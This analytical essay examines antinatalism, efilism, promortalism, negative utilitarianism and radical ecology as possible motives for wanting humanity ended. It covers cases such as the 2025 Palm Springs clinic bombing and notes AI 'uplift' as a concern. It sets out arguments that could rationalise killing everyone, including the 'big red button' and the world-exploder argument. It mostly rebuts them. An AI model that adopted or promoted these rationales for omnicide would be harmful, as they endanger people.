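# Misanthropic, antinatalist and radical ecological ideologies as sources of intent to end humanity

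## What it means to want humanity gone

Some people believe that the world would be better without human beings. Antinatalists, who object to creating new people, often believe this because every life contains suffering. Some radical environmentalists believe it because humans harm other species, and a smaller, less philosophical group believes it out of plain hatred of people. Most who think this way have never hurt anyone, and many reject violence on principle, but a few have attacked others in the name of these ideas. Capable AI models have made the subject more pressing because they might help an attacker do more harm than he or she could alone.

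Philosophers, police, journalists and adherents of these ideologies use the same words to mean different things, and whether a given person is dangerous depends on which meaning applies to them.

### The ideologies and where they part

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong, or at least usually wrong. The word was once used for state policies that hold down birth rates, such as China's one-child policy. According to Morioka's *What Is Antinatalism?* (2021), the philosopher David Benatar brought it into ethics in 2006. He argued that the pains of a life count against starting it, while the pleasures missing from a life that never starts harm nobody. Morioka distinguishes "birth negation", which is regret that people came into existence, from "procreation negation", which is the view that people should not create more people. A person can hold one without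 the other. Morioka admits to a private form of birth negation but does not count himself an antinatalist, because the feeling concerns only his own life. The term does not cover people who simply choose not to have children.

Antinatalism's connection to extinction depends on how strictly one takes it. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), Matti Häyry suggests that people who want fewer births are really selective pronatalists. People who want no births at all have to justify the eventual end of humankind, since a world without births leads there, but they need not welcome it. Extinctionism is the belief that this end would be good, whatever means of reaching it the believer accepts or rejects.

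Efilism is an online offshoot of antinatalism whose followers want all sentient life to end, including animals. The name is "life" spelled backwards. Morioka traces it to about 2010 and a YouTuber who posts as Inmendham. Antinatalists can limit themselves to asking people to stop having children, but no one can persuade animals to stop reproducing. Ending wild animal life would require someone to act on the animals, so efilists face the question of force sooner than other antinatalists do.

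Promortalism is the view that it is better for those already alive to die than to go on living. Writers on extremism disagree about what else the word covers. Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) describes promortalists as people who permit or even promote suicide but oppose harming others. Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) uses the word for people who think that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, voluntarily or not, which is a possible motive for murder. Philosophers normally use the word only for the judgement that death is better than continued life. Sullivan-Bissett's *Better to Return Whence We Came* argues that Benatar's premises lead to promortalism in that sense, a conclusion Benatar rejects.

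Negative utilitarianism underlies some of these positions. This moral theory gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and its strong versions make that priority absolute. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out, as a problem for the theory, that it seems to call for destroying humanity because nobody would be left to suffer. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres thinks that at least some versions make a "world-exploder" the most ethical actor.

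Deep ecology starts instead from the view that living nature has value independent of its use to humans. This view doesn't require humans to disappear, though some people have concluded that they should. Les Knight began the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991 to persuade everyone to stop breeding so that the biosphere could recover.

Anti-technology extremism is support for violence against modern technology or industrial society as a whole. Its best-known writer, the American mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski, wanted the industrial system to collapse but humanity to survive. Eco-extremism is a violent current that began in Mexico in 2011. Its followers share Kaczynski's hostility to civilisation, but they are also hostile to humans as such and have no political programme.

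Police and security services have recently added the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence that comes from hatred of society or humanity and serves no political goal. Baumgartner's examples include No Lives Matter, an offshoot of an online network that preys on minors. Its followers want collapse and annihilation, with nothing to follow. "Need for Chaos" is a survey scale that measures the wish to see the existing order destroyed, and someone can score high on it without holding any of the doctrines above.

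The labels don't fit real people well. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 called himself a promortalist, the FBI referred to "nihilistic ideations", and journalists called him an efilist, as in The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). Pozzoli also calls him an efilist and finds that he used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably. Baumgartner classifies the attack as nihilistic but reports the researcher Marc-André Argentino's objection that a nihilist denies that morality binds anyone, whereas an efilist believes in a duty to end sentient life. Argentino seems right, and the distinction matters in practice because a person who acts from duty has a goal and may care whether an attack advances it.

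### Four steps from belief to ability

For an opinion about humanity to lead to extinction, someone must judge that extinction would be good, accept that people may die without their consent to bring it about, act on that view, and be able to succeed. Public discussion often conflates these four separate conditions.

Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want humanity to die out but, as Torres notes in *Agential Risks* (2016), they reject violence and coercion as means of achieving this.

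Accepting killing is a different matter. Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* quotes Gary Mosher, who makes the Inmendham videos, on how to make something go extinct: "You have to kill the generation." He adds that he doesn't prefer violence and is only stating what extinction would take. Someone who adopts that as an aim intends omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings, which is the most dangerous form of extinction intent. It is hard to tell from a video how firmly anyone holds such a view. Pozzoli reports that several prominent efilists have justified violence, played it down or called for it. But the efilist forum on Reddit had rules against violent speech, though its moderators may mainly have wanted to keep Reddit from closing it.

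The Palm Springs bomber did act, but he was not trying to end humanity that morning. He said that he wanted "to get people's attention", and he chose the clinic as a symbol of procreation. Attacks by extinctionists should therefore not all be counted as attempts at extinction. Torres overlooks this distinction when discussing James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010. Torres answers "Yes, probably" to the question of whether Lee would have pressed a button that sterilised every human on Earth. That may be right, but it is a guess about a dead man, and Lee actually demanded different television programmes and an end to births.

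Nobody has ever had both the wish to end humanity and the ability to do it. Torres's account of Aum Shinrikyo shows how far short a determined group can fall. The Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to set off an apocalyptic war. Twelve people died and up to 5,000 fell ill. Aum's followers expected to survive the war, so the cult was never extinctionist. A group's ability to end humanity does not necessarily grow with its belief in doing so.

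### Being extinct and going extinct

Two people can agree that extinction by pandemic would be terrible, but for quite different reasons. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Someone who cares only about the process objects that some 8 billion people would suffer and die early. On this view, humanity's absence afterward harms nobody, because everyone is dead. Someone who also cares about the state objects that extinction would prevent future people from existing. Carl Sagan once put their number at 500 trillion, assuming humanity lasted another 10 million years.

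The standard test case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference in badness is greater between the first two outcomes. Parfit thought it was much greater between the last two, because only the death of the last people ends humanity's whole future. According to Torres, people who care only about the process of going extinct think the badness levels off when the last person dies, while Parfit thinks it rises sharply.

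Extinctionists disagree with both on this point. They think things improve once the last person has gone, because human suffering, or human destruction of nature, has stopped. Their reasoning resembles Parfit's in form but assumes a bad future instead of a good one. If the future holds mostly misery, then ending all human life matters far more than ending 99% of it.

But this judgement is only about the end state. An extinctionist can make it and still regard bringing extinction about violently as an atrocity, and most philosophers who defend extinction do. Benatar accepts a species dying out but not somebody killing it off. Extinctionists have a reason to kill if they think a good enough end state can outweigh what is done to reach it, but not if they treat consent as a fixed limit, however much they would welcome the result.

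Torres also notes that some futurists count any successors, including digital ones, as human, so by their definition *Homo sapiens* could vanish without human extinction. Torres classes people who would welcome such a replacement as pro-extinctionists. The label fits Torres's definition, but these people want humanity to have a greater successor, whereas antinatalists, misanthropes and radical ecologists want it to have none.

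### Extinction, mass killing and collapse

Many people who sound as though they want everyone dead want something less. In *Agential Risks*, Torres divides existential catastrophes into extinction and stagnation, a severe and permanent loss that humanity survives, such as a return to Stone Age living conditions. Someone who aims at extinction, unlike someone who aims at stagnation, must not mind dying and must want everyone else dead too. Most terrorists meet neither condition, because their goals require survivors. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland if everyone were dead. As of 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that had combined mass suicide with the wish to kill everyone else.

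Bringing down a civilisation requires neither. Torres gives the example of Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer and in 2004 used it to flatten buildings in his town. Heemeyer was the only person to die. Torres asks what somebody with the same rage against civilisation as a whole might do, and Kaczynski is the obvious example. Mass killing is also a separate aim. Aum wanted a war that a chosen group would survive, and some school shooters, on Torres's reading, want only to kill as many people as possible before they die.

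Pursuing these aims can kill similar numbers of people. Eight billion people depend on industrial farming, transport and medicine, and a sudden collapse would kill a great many of them, whatever the person who caused it intended. Torres concedes that people might die in the revolution Kaczynski wanted, though their deaths were not its goal.

The aim matters a lot for forecasting, though, because it shapes the choice of means. In *Who would destroy the world?* Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon very likely to kill everyone over one that would leave more people suffering. By that standard, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the rest in misery could be worse than doing nothing. An enemy of industrial society would prefer the weapon that left survivors. Torres assumes that such people plan consistently, but the record of real attackers gives little reason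 to expect this.

### Someone who wants it and a tool that permits it

Torres calls the connection between motive and means the "agent-tool coupling". A tool is any technology someone could use to achieve a goal, and an agent is anything that can choose its own actions. A deliberate catastrophe needs both. Torres compares two worlds to show that the agents matter as well as the weapons. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, but the people are peaceful. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but the people are psychopaths. Counting weapons alone would make the second world look safer. Torres complained that scholars of existential risk had focused on the weapons and said little about the people.

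The comparison is slightly oversimplified, since no real population consists entirely of peaceful people, and a few exceptions are enough to cause a catastrophe if access to the means is wide enough. Torres's own calculation about accidents illustrates this. Suppose that 500 people in a world of 10 billion each have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake is 0.99^500, or less than 1%, so the chance that somebody presses a button in a given decade is more than 99%. The result is the same if the 1% is the chance of a deliberate press. The calculation also shows that a catastrophe can happen without anybody wanting one, although ideology is relevant only to deliberate catastrophes.

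*Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when one actor has both the capability and the motive to cause a catastrophe. So far the two have mostly been separate. States with nuclear weapons could kill on an enormous scale but want to survive, while the people who would welcome the end of humanity have had guns and home-made bombs at most. The worry is that AI could narrow this gap by giving individuals knowledge and skill that used to require a laboratory or a government. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the ability an AI model gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook.

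Whether the worry is justified depends on how many people believe humanity should end, and how many of them accept killing as a way to end it. It also depends on how many have acted on that belief, what they were trying to achieve, and what AI changes for people who have the motive but lack the means. Even a widespread belief would matter little if almost nobody acted on it, but a handful of willing people would be enough to matter if AI gave them the means to act.

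## Antinatalism, efilism and the philosophical case for ending life

Most philosophers who defend extinction reject killing as a means to it, but a few people have adopted similar arguments, often in a simpler form online, without ruling it out. The texts show where the two groups disagree and how good the philosophers' reasons are for rejecting killing.

### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm to the one who does so. He thinks this holds for every sentient being, though he writes mostly about humans, who can decide not to have children. He adds that the harm grows with each generation. If every couple has three children, he calculates, the first couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations.

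His argument starts from four judgements. The presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it. The absence of pleasure, however, is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* reproduces the table in which Benatar applies these judgements to a possible person, X:

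| X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|
| Pain is present: bad | Pain is absent: good |
| Pleasure is present: good | Pleasure is absent: not bad |

Benatar then compares the two columns row by row. Never existing is better in terms of pain, because no pain is better than some pain. Neither column is better in terms of pleasure, because X's pleasures are good for X, but if X never exists, nobody goes without them. Compared with never existing, existing therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage. The amounts of pain and pleasure don't affect this result, so a single headache in a long and happy life would make that life a harm. The one exception is a life with no pain, and Benatar thinks we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing.

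Benatar later replied to critics in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012). He suspects that most people accept the asymmetry until they see what it implies, and he defends it as the best explanation of four common opinions. People think they have a duty not to create a miserable person, but no duty to create a happy one. They find it strange to have a child for that child's sake, but not strange to avoid having one for its sake. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret for a happy child's sake that it was never born. And people feel sad about those who suffer in distant countries, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

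The asymmetry shows only that existence does some harm, which might be tiny, so Benatar needs a second argument to show that the harm is large. He thinks most people overrate their lives because they remember good experiences better than bad ones, get used to misfortune and compare themselves with others who are no better off. Critics reply that many people are glad to be alive, which is evidence that their lives are good. Elizabeth Harman accepts that hunger and tiredness are real harms but argues that goods such as loving relationships outweigh them.

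Other critics dispute the table. Thaddeus Metz would call the absence of pain "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good", which makes the columns symmetrical. He explains the opinion about duties with a simpler rule, that people may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this rule only restates the opinion, and that Metz doesn't explain the uninhabited island. Rivka Weinberg points out that a miserable child would exist to have a complaint, while a happy child whom nobody created would not. Benatar replies that she looks only at what happens when people violate a duty. If they had created the happy child, a real person would have benefited, and Weinberg doesn't explain why this doesn't matter.

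Skott Brill objects that if pleasure is good in itself, a world without it must be worse. Benatar accepts that it is good for beings who exist to have pleasure, but not that it is good for there to be beings who have it. To show why, he imagines "shmersons", who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and asks whether the world is worse without them.

These replies are mostly effective, but Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds a gap that none of them fills. Suppose each half of life A contains a mild pleasure worth 1 and no pain. By Benatar's own account, A is neither better nor worse than never existing. The first half of life B contains pleasure worth 5, and the second a mild pain worth −1. Benatar has to say that B is worse than never existing because it contains pain. Yet B seems clearly better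 than A, since the extra pleasure outweighs the small pain. If B is better than A, and A is as good as never existing, then B can't be worse than never existing. Benatar assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad, but his own view of painless lives gives him a reason to reject that assumption. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the asymmetry but denies that it shows it is better never to exist. Campbell Brown finds that the same part of the theory ranks lives in dubious ways.

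Benatar could answer that people may accept pain for the sake of pleasure within an existing life, but that avoiding harm takes priority when they create a new life. He suggests something like this in his reply to Weinberg. But anyone who accepted that priority could reach antinatalism directly, without the asymmetry.

### Dying out and killing off

Benatar concludes that the ideal number of people is zero, and that humanity should reach it sooner rather than later. Whenever humanity ends, its last generation will suffer, because there will be no younger people to grow food and run hospitals. Delay doesn't remove that suffering, and it adds generations of people who come to harm. The only delay he is willing to consider is a planned decline, in which people have a limited number of children so that fewer people face the end. He isn't sure that even this would reduce the total harm.

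David Benatar distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people do not replace themselves, from "killing-extinction". He considers and rejects a programme of "speciecide" by antinatalists who turn promortalist. He argues that killing cuts lives short and so adds an early death to the harm of having been born. It also wrongs people, whereas nobody does wrong when someone dies naturally at the end of a full life. These reasons rest on his view that no life is worth starting but most are worth continuing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on.

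Much depends on this distinction, and Metz and David DeGrazia doubt that there are two standards. They intend this as a defence of having children, since if most lives are worth continuing, most are worth starting. But a pessimist convinced that few lives are worth starting could use the same reasoning to conclude that few are worth continuing. Benatar also admits that he assumes death is bad for the person who dies. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny this, because the dead no longer exist to suffer anything. An antinatalist who agreed with them would lose one of Benatar's reasons against killing and have to rely on the other, that killing wrongs people.

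Benatar's antinatalism depends for its ban on killing on a wider moral outlook that a reader may not share. When he asks whether people may have a few more children to ease humanity's decline, he treats two approaches as plausible and does not choose between them. One aims at the smallest total harm, and the other respects rights or duties even when breaking them would reduce harm. This may not matter much for a question about births, but someone who applied the first approach to everything would have no fixed objection to killing, since they would weigh the harm of each death against the births it prevented. Benatar never applies it this way.

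Benatar's misanthropic argument, which concerns the harm people cause, depends even more on that outlook. He claims that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and that humans are such a species. A good enough reason can defeat this duty. His evidence includes genocides, but also the more than 63 billion land animals and 103.6 billion aquatic animals that humans kill every year. He estimates that an average meat-eater eats at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. Benatar argues that if people bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans, everyone would condemn the breeders. He accepts that some children might do enough good to make up for the harm, but doubts that any parents could know this beforehand.

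Benatar states that this duty requires people only to refrain from having children themselves. It does not permit them to kill members of a dangerous species or to stop others from breeding. But that limit does not follow from the number of animals people eat. A 20-year-old meat-eater has yet to eat most of those 1,690 animals, so if only the harm to animals mattered, it would count against the 20-year-old's survival as well as against a baby's conception. The objection to killing the 20-year-old depends on a separate belief that nobody may kill a person for the harm he or she will probably do. The asymmetry argument, by contrast, is about the interests of the person who might exist, so it leads more easily to respect for the interests of people who already do.

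### Pessimists before Benatar

Hopes for an end to human life are much older than the word "antinatalism". The Syrian poet al-Ma'arri wrote in the eleventh century that a people would do better to perish than to multiply. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), the antinatalists Häyry and Sukenick read the whole history of Western philosophy as a reaction to such feelings. They argue that human life has no obvious meaning and that philosophers therefore had to invent purposes for it.

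Lo Sapio (2024) names the German philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and Eduard von Hartmann as forerunners of the modern view. Mogensen notes that Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if the earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Schopenhauer suspected that people guided by reason alone would feel too much compassion for the next generation to burden it with existence. But he did not think death was a way out, because he held that individual people are only appearances of an underlying will, which death leaves untouched.

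Von Hartmann wanted the escape to be collective. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) he argued that one person's renunciation achieves nothing, because the force behind the world goes on producing new creatures. He hoped for a distant time when most of the will in the world would be concentrated in humanity, people would generally understand that existence is misery, and communications would be good enough for them to decide together to stop willing, which would end the whole world. Until then, he wanted people to take a full part in life and progress. This is extinction on a larger scale than most antinatalists imagine, but it requires such wide agreement that a lone attacker could contribute nothing to it.

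Marie Huot, a French campaigner for animals, told an interviewer in 1892 that if she ever had the means to blow up the universe, herself included, she would become a criminal that day.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers returned to Huot's scenario in the 1950s to discredit a moral theory. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory. R. N. Smart published the English version in 1958, in response to Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would therefore make the benevolent world-exploder who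 used it a saviour.

Mogensen points out a mistake in the argument that negative utilitarianism supports human extinction. Killing all humans would end human suffering, but animals would go on suffering, and a negative utilitarian has to count their suffering too. The theory supports the extinction of everything that can suffer, but not of humans alone, unless someone can show that animals would suffer less without us.

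Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that rival theories can also justify killing everyone. Traditional utilitarians seek the greatest total well-being after subtracting suffering. Their theory implies that killing everyone alive would be right if they were replaced with beings who would be slightly happier in total, even if the people killed were living in a paradise with no suffering. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than killing everyone to prevent suffering, because killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, generally seems less bad than killing to make room for happier beings.

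Traditional utilitarians might reply that killing everyone would never have the best results in practice. Knutsson thinks that negative utilitarians can say the same. After human extinction, more wild animals might live and suffer, and if all sentient life on earth disappeared, creatures that suffer might evolve again. Humans might also have reduced suffering elsewhere if they had survived. He lists considerations on the other side, and concludes only that nobody has shown that one theory is more likely than the other to recommend killing everyone. He also rejects the defence that utilitarians should cultivate habits that would stop them from killing. He argues that if killing everyone would have the best results, utilitarianism still makes it right, and that it might even be best for some powerful person to be prepared to do it.

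This is persuasive as a comparison of theories, but less reassuring about what adherents might do, because a theory's dangerous implication is no less dangerous when another theory shares it. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article reports that most antinatalists avoid arguing from negative utilitarianism, partly because it seems to lead to promortalism.

### When mainstream theories turn against survival

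People who are not negative utilitarians can also doubt that humanity should continue. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a related conclusion from assumptions that many philosophers find plausible. The argument concerns "tortured" lives, which are extremely bad, and "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living.

The first assumption is that some number *m* of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives, then *m* tortured lives would be at least as good as *m* × *k* lousy lives, which contradicts the assumption. The other main assumption is that enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of good ones. So adding any number of wonderful lives to the world, along with enough lousy lives, makes the world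 worse. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so adding it in their place also makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives are added.

The proof also relies on assumptions about ranking, for example that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Mogensen thinks that giving up these assumptions would do little to avoid the conclusion. If humanity continues, there will almost certainly be at least one more tortured life, so the conclusion appears to favour extinction.

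Mogensen does not endorse the argument, and gives two reasons why extinction does not strictly follow from it. First, "tortured" might mean something so terrible that we cannot be sure anyone will ever live such a life. Second, the argument only ranks outcomes, which does not determine what anyone should do. We might have strong reasons to preserve humanity, or never to kill, that do not depend on which population is best.

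Under other respected ethical theories, whether humanity should survive depends on facts about animals. Total utilitarians usually favour survival, because the future could contain so many happy people. But vertebrates on land have declined in number by an average of 28% over forty years, and if wild animals have good lives, human survival may destroy more happiness than it adds. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, some versions of critical-level utilitarianism count those lives as making the world worse, so the destruction of wildlife is a point in humanity's favour. Someone who wants to prove that humanity should end can therefore find support in academic ethics, but that support may vanish with a different estimate of how a mouse or a fish feels, which makes it a poor basis for doing anything irreversible.

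### Efilism and the red button

Efilists leave little room for such doubts. The Reddit group that The New Republic and The Intercept identified after the Palm Springs bombing defined efilism as the view that nothing in the universe is a greater problem than DNA and the suffering of conscious beings. Gary Mosher, the YouTuber known as Inmendham, describes life as four connected processes: consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction. In his account, addiction drives the other three, because creatures want things, suffer until they get them and then want more. Mosher does not demand that followers live up to the doctrine, and has said he has no problem with an antinatalist who has a child tomorrow, as long as that person understands the principle and wants to follow it.

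This makes efilism undemanding in private life, but its goal is to end all sentient life. Efilists often explain this goal with a thought experiment, the "big red button", in which pressing a button would do this at once and without pain. An efilist would press it. The scenario is Smart's, but he used it to show that a theory must be wrong, while efilists use it to present their ideal.

Someone who would press the button does not necessarily plan to hurt anyone. The imaginary device works perfectly, causes no fear and leaves nobody to grieve, unlike real violence. By the reasoning that justifies pressing the button, an attack that killed some people and left others injured or bereaved could easily add to total suffering. But anyone who would press the button has accepted that it can be right to kill billions of people who would refuse if asked. The remaining objections to a real attack are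 the practical ones that it might fail or cause too much suffering.

Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, dismisses efilism as "more human hubris". Benatar has also called the ambition to end wild animals' suffering hubris, because nothing in the human record suggests that we are good at reducing suffering. But he has also said that if antinatalism means that coming into existence has negative value, there might be some reason to prevent wild animals from breeding, unless stronger reasons count against interfering.

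Matti Häyry tested Benatar's position with a story about Marzipan, the last guinea pig. The last human alive is dying, and Marzipan is healthy but will soon be miserable without care. Häyry expected Benatar to agree that the dying person may kill her painlessly. Benatar answered that killing her would be right if she were already suffering unspeakably, but harder to justify if she could still live normally for a significant period. He gives weight to her interest in continuing to live, even though her death would be painless and affect no other creature. An efilist who would press the button gives that interest no weight against the suffering to come.

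### Where permission to kill comes in

Efilism differs from most antinatalism in that it considers all sentient life, gives suffering absolute priority and disregards consent. Only disregarding consent is enough to permit killing, though the other two positions make killing easier to accept.

Counting all sentient life does not by itself lead to violence, and Benatar is an example of someone who counts it. But it raises the question of whether to use force on animals, and not only for efilists. Knight and the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, both critics of efilism, would leave wild animals alone, but they face the same question with domestic ones. Knight wants to phase out pets and livestock before humans disappear, and MacCormack has proposed sterilising farm animals. Neither wants to force anything on humans. Someone used to overriding an animal's consent for its own good may find it harder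 to explain why humans should be treated differently.

Giving suffering absolute priority also doesn't by itself justify ending humanity without consent. Mogensen's tortured-lives argument gives extreme suffering absolute priority in ranking populations, but leaves open what anyone may do. Häyry leans towards negative utilitarianism and wants humanity to end, but only by free and informed choice. He calls his position Vexan, for "voluntarily extinctionist antinatalism".

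The case for killing everyone depends on rejecting the idea that people's refusal limits what others may do to them. Without that limit, even a theory that values happiness can justify the killing, as Knutsson's example of the happy replacements shows.

Some adherents reach this step through an argument about consent. Seana Shiffrin and others have argued that procreation is wrong because it imposes harm on someone who has not agreed to it. In their view, a passer-by may break a trapped man's arm to pull him from a car that is about to explode, since this saves him from something worse. But a millionaire may not drop gold bars from a plane onto a crowd of comfortably off people and break someone's arm, even if the injured person ends up a million dollars richer. They liken having a child to dropping the gold, because nobody was in danger before the child existed.

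The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* (2025) describes the complaint that nobody consents to being born as the central premise of antinatalism. Benatar's argument doesn't rest on this premise, but it mattered to the Palm Springs bomber, who complained that nobody had asked him before bringing him into the world. He might have thought that if every birth violates somebody's consent, preventing births by force protects more consent than it violates.

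The argument about consent doesn't support that conclusion. It permits harm without consent only to save the same person from something worse, as with the man in the car. Killing a person to prevent the births of others doesn't meet that condition. Killing people to spare them their own future suffering doesn't meet it either, because living adults, unlike the trapped man, have time to answer, and most would say that they want to live. An attacker who kills them anyway must believe that their judgement of their own lives doesn't count. Benatar's claim that people overrate their lives could help someone towards that belief. But Benatar draws no such conclusion, and a person's mistake about how happy they are doesn't give a stranger the right to decide whether they live.

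### How antinatalists have answered the charge of violence

Benatar had rejected speciecide nearly twenty years before the bombing, and critics had already warned of violence. Christine Overall argued in 2012 that his views might lead to more killing of baby girls and more violence against pregnant women. Benatar replied that she had offered no specific evidence, and that women might benefit if people stopped seeing them mainly as mothers. He considers contraception and early abortion morally required, but thinks the state should not impose them. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, most antinatalist authors likewise see strong moral reasons not to force their view on anyone, and don't expect people to adopt it.

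Häyry's 2024 statement of Vexan rules out manipulation as well as coercion. *Bioethics and the value of human life* (2024), a reply to a critic of bioethicists who question whether human life is valuable, argues that mass murder attracts censure because it tends to make matters worse. It also notes that the philosopher G. E. Moore thought this conclusion might be hasty. Unlike Häyry's objection, this one holds only if mass murder does make matters worse.

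The day after the May 2025 bombing, Mosher posted a video condemning it. He attributed the attack to loneliness, despondency and sometimes madness, and described people with "low investment in their existence" as dangerous. This may be a fair account of the bomber, who reported a personality disorder and had recently lost his closest friend. But Mosher blames the attack on character and does not address the doctrine that ending all life is the right goal. Benatar can condemn such an attack on his own theory, because he thinks that killing wrongs the person killed. Mosher warns his followers about the kind of person who carries out these attacks, but gives them no reason within the doctrine to condemn one.

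Reddit banned the efilism group for violating its rules on self-harm, while other antinatalist groups stayed open. Academic antinatalists still stress the difference between starting lives and continuing them. Lougheed (2026) argues in *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?* that people who think no life is worth starting can consistently try to improve existing lives, and can even hope for those lives to be much longer.

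## Radical ecology, anti-technology thought and eco-extremism

Antinatalists and efilists object to suffering, whereas radical ecologists object to the harm people do to other living things. An efilist who pressed the red button would destroy every forest that a radical ecologist wants to save, while an ecologist who wanted humanity gone for nature's sake would need other life to survive. But most radical ecologists don't want humanity gone. Some want smaller families, others want an end to industry, and only a few texts advocate everyone's death.

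### Fewer people, by consent

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess introduced the term "deep ecology" in 1973. He contrasted it with a "shallow" ecology that mainly tries to reduce environmental damage. According to *The Dream of the Biocentric Community and the Structure of Utopias* (2011), a critical study, he wanted a global rescue programme starting with a radical change in the Western world view, and insisted that this was "visionary" rather than utopian.

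In 1984 Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions summed up their principles in eight points, which Queen's University in Canada reproduces as *The Deep Ecology Platform* (2022). They held that human and nonhuman life both have value in themselves, as does the variety of living things, which people have no right to reduce "except to satisfy vital needs". They considered human interference with nature already excessive and getting worse. Their fifth point is that human life and culture could flourish with far fewer people, and that nonhuman life can flourish only if there are far fewer.

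The first point counts human flourishing among the things that have value in themselves. The fifth point is therefore not a call for mass death, though it could be mistaken for one if read alone. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, connects the wish to exterminate people with deep ecology, whose thinkers often value other living things as much as humans or more. But equal value is no more a reason to remove humans than to remove wolves. To conclude that humans should go extinct, an ecologist must also believe either that people are worth less than what they destroy or that they do not belong to nature at all.

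In *Ecosophy, Population, and Sustainable Development*, an essay written in 1989, Naess (2005) asked whether 10 billion people, 1 billion or 100 million would best satisfy human needs and aspirations. He didn't choose a number, but he concluded that the best population would be smaller than that of the time, a little over 5 billion. He considered only human interests because he thought many people wrongly assumed that a smaller population would benefit only animals and plants. He also thought campaigners who cared mainly about nature could honestly use human-centred arguments 90% of the time, provided they believed them.

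Naess placed most of the blame on rich countries. He expressed the damage people do as (Pu + Cu) × N, where Pu is unsustainable production, Cu is unsustainable consumption and N is the number of people. He roughly estimated that the average person in a rich country does 10, 50 or 100 times as much harm in daily life as a poor person, so a rich country of 5 million does as much harm as 50, 250 or even 500 million poor people. He wanted rich nations to reduce their own populations, and called any attempt to raise their birth rates an insult to poor countries. Critics often suspect deep ecologists of wanting the world's poor to disappear, which is nearly the reverse of his position.

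Naess wanted to reduce the population through family planning. In 1980 about half the women in the World Fertility Survey wanted no more children, and many had no contraceptives. Using Chinese data, Naess estimated that a country needs 100 full-time family planning workers per million inhabitants, and that the world needed at least 100,000 more. He thought the right to procreate should cover only one child. He considered making procreation a privilege, like driving a car, but decided that this went too far. His reliance on China is a weakness, because officials there enforced birth limits with fines and forced abortions. Naess admitted that enacting population policy raises grave ethical problems, but he did not explain where persuasion should stop. He wanted activists to oppose the destruction of nature "vigorously but non-violently", and the population decline he had in mind would take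 generations.

Les Knight's Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks for much more than Naess did, since its target is a population of zero, but it permits even less pressure. Knight's slogan is "May we live long and die out". According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia*, the movement treats voluntary measures as the only realistic strategy. Such measures could realistically lower the population, but they would almost certainly not end it. If 99% of people stopped having children and 1% carried on, about 80 million people would remain in the childbearing communities, many times more than lived on Earth before farming began. Knight must therefore accept that the movement will probably fail, because only force could stop the last few people who refused.

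The Church of Euthanasia, led by Chris Korda, has one commandment, which forbids procreation. Its followers borrow from Dadaism, an early twentieth-century art movement that used nonsense as protest, and stage provocations with slogans that seem to recommend suicide. This style makes it hard to tell whether they are promoting a real programme or only performing, and the same is true of several texts that call for mass death.

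### Texts that welcome mass death

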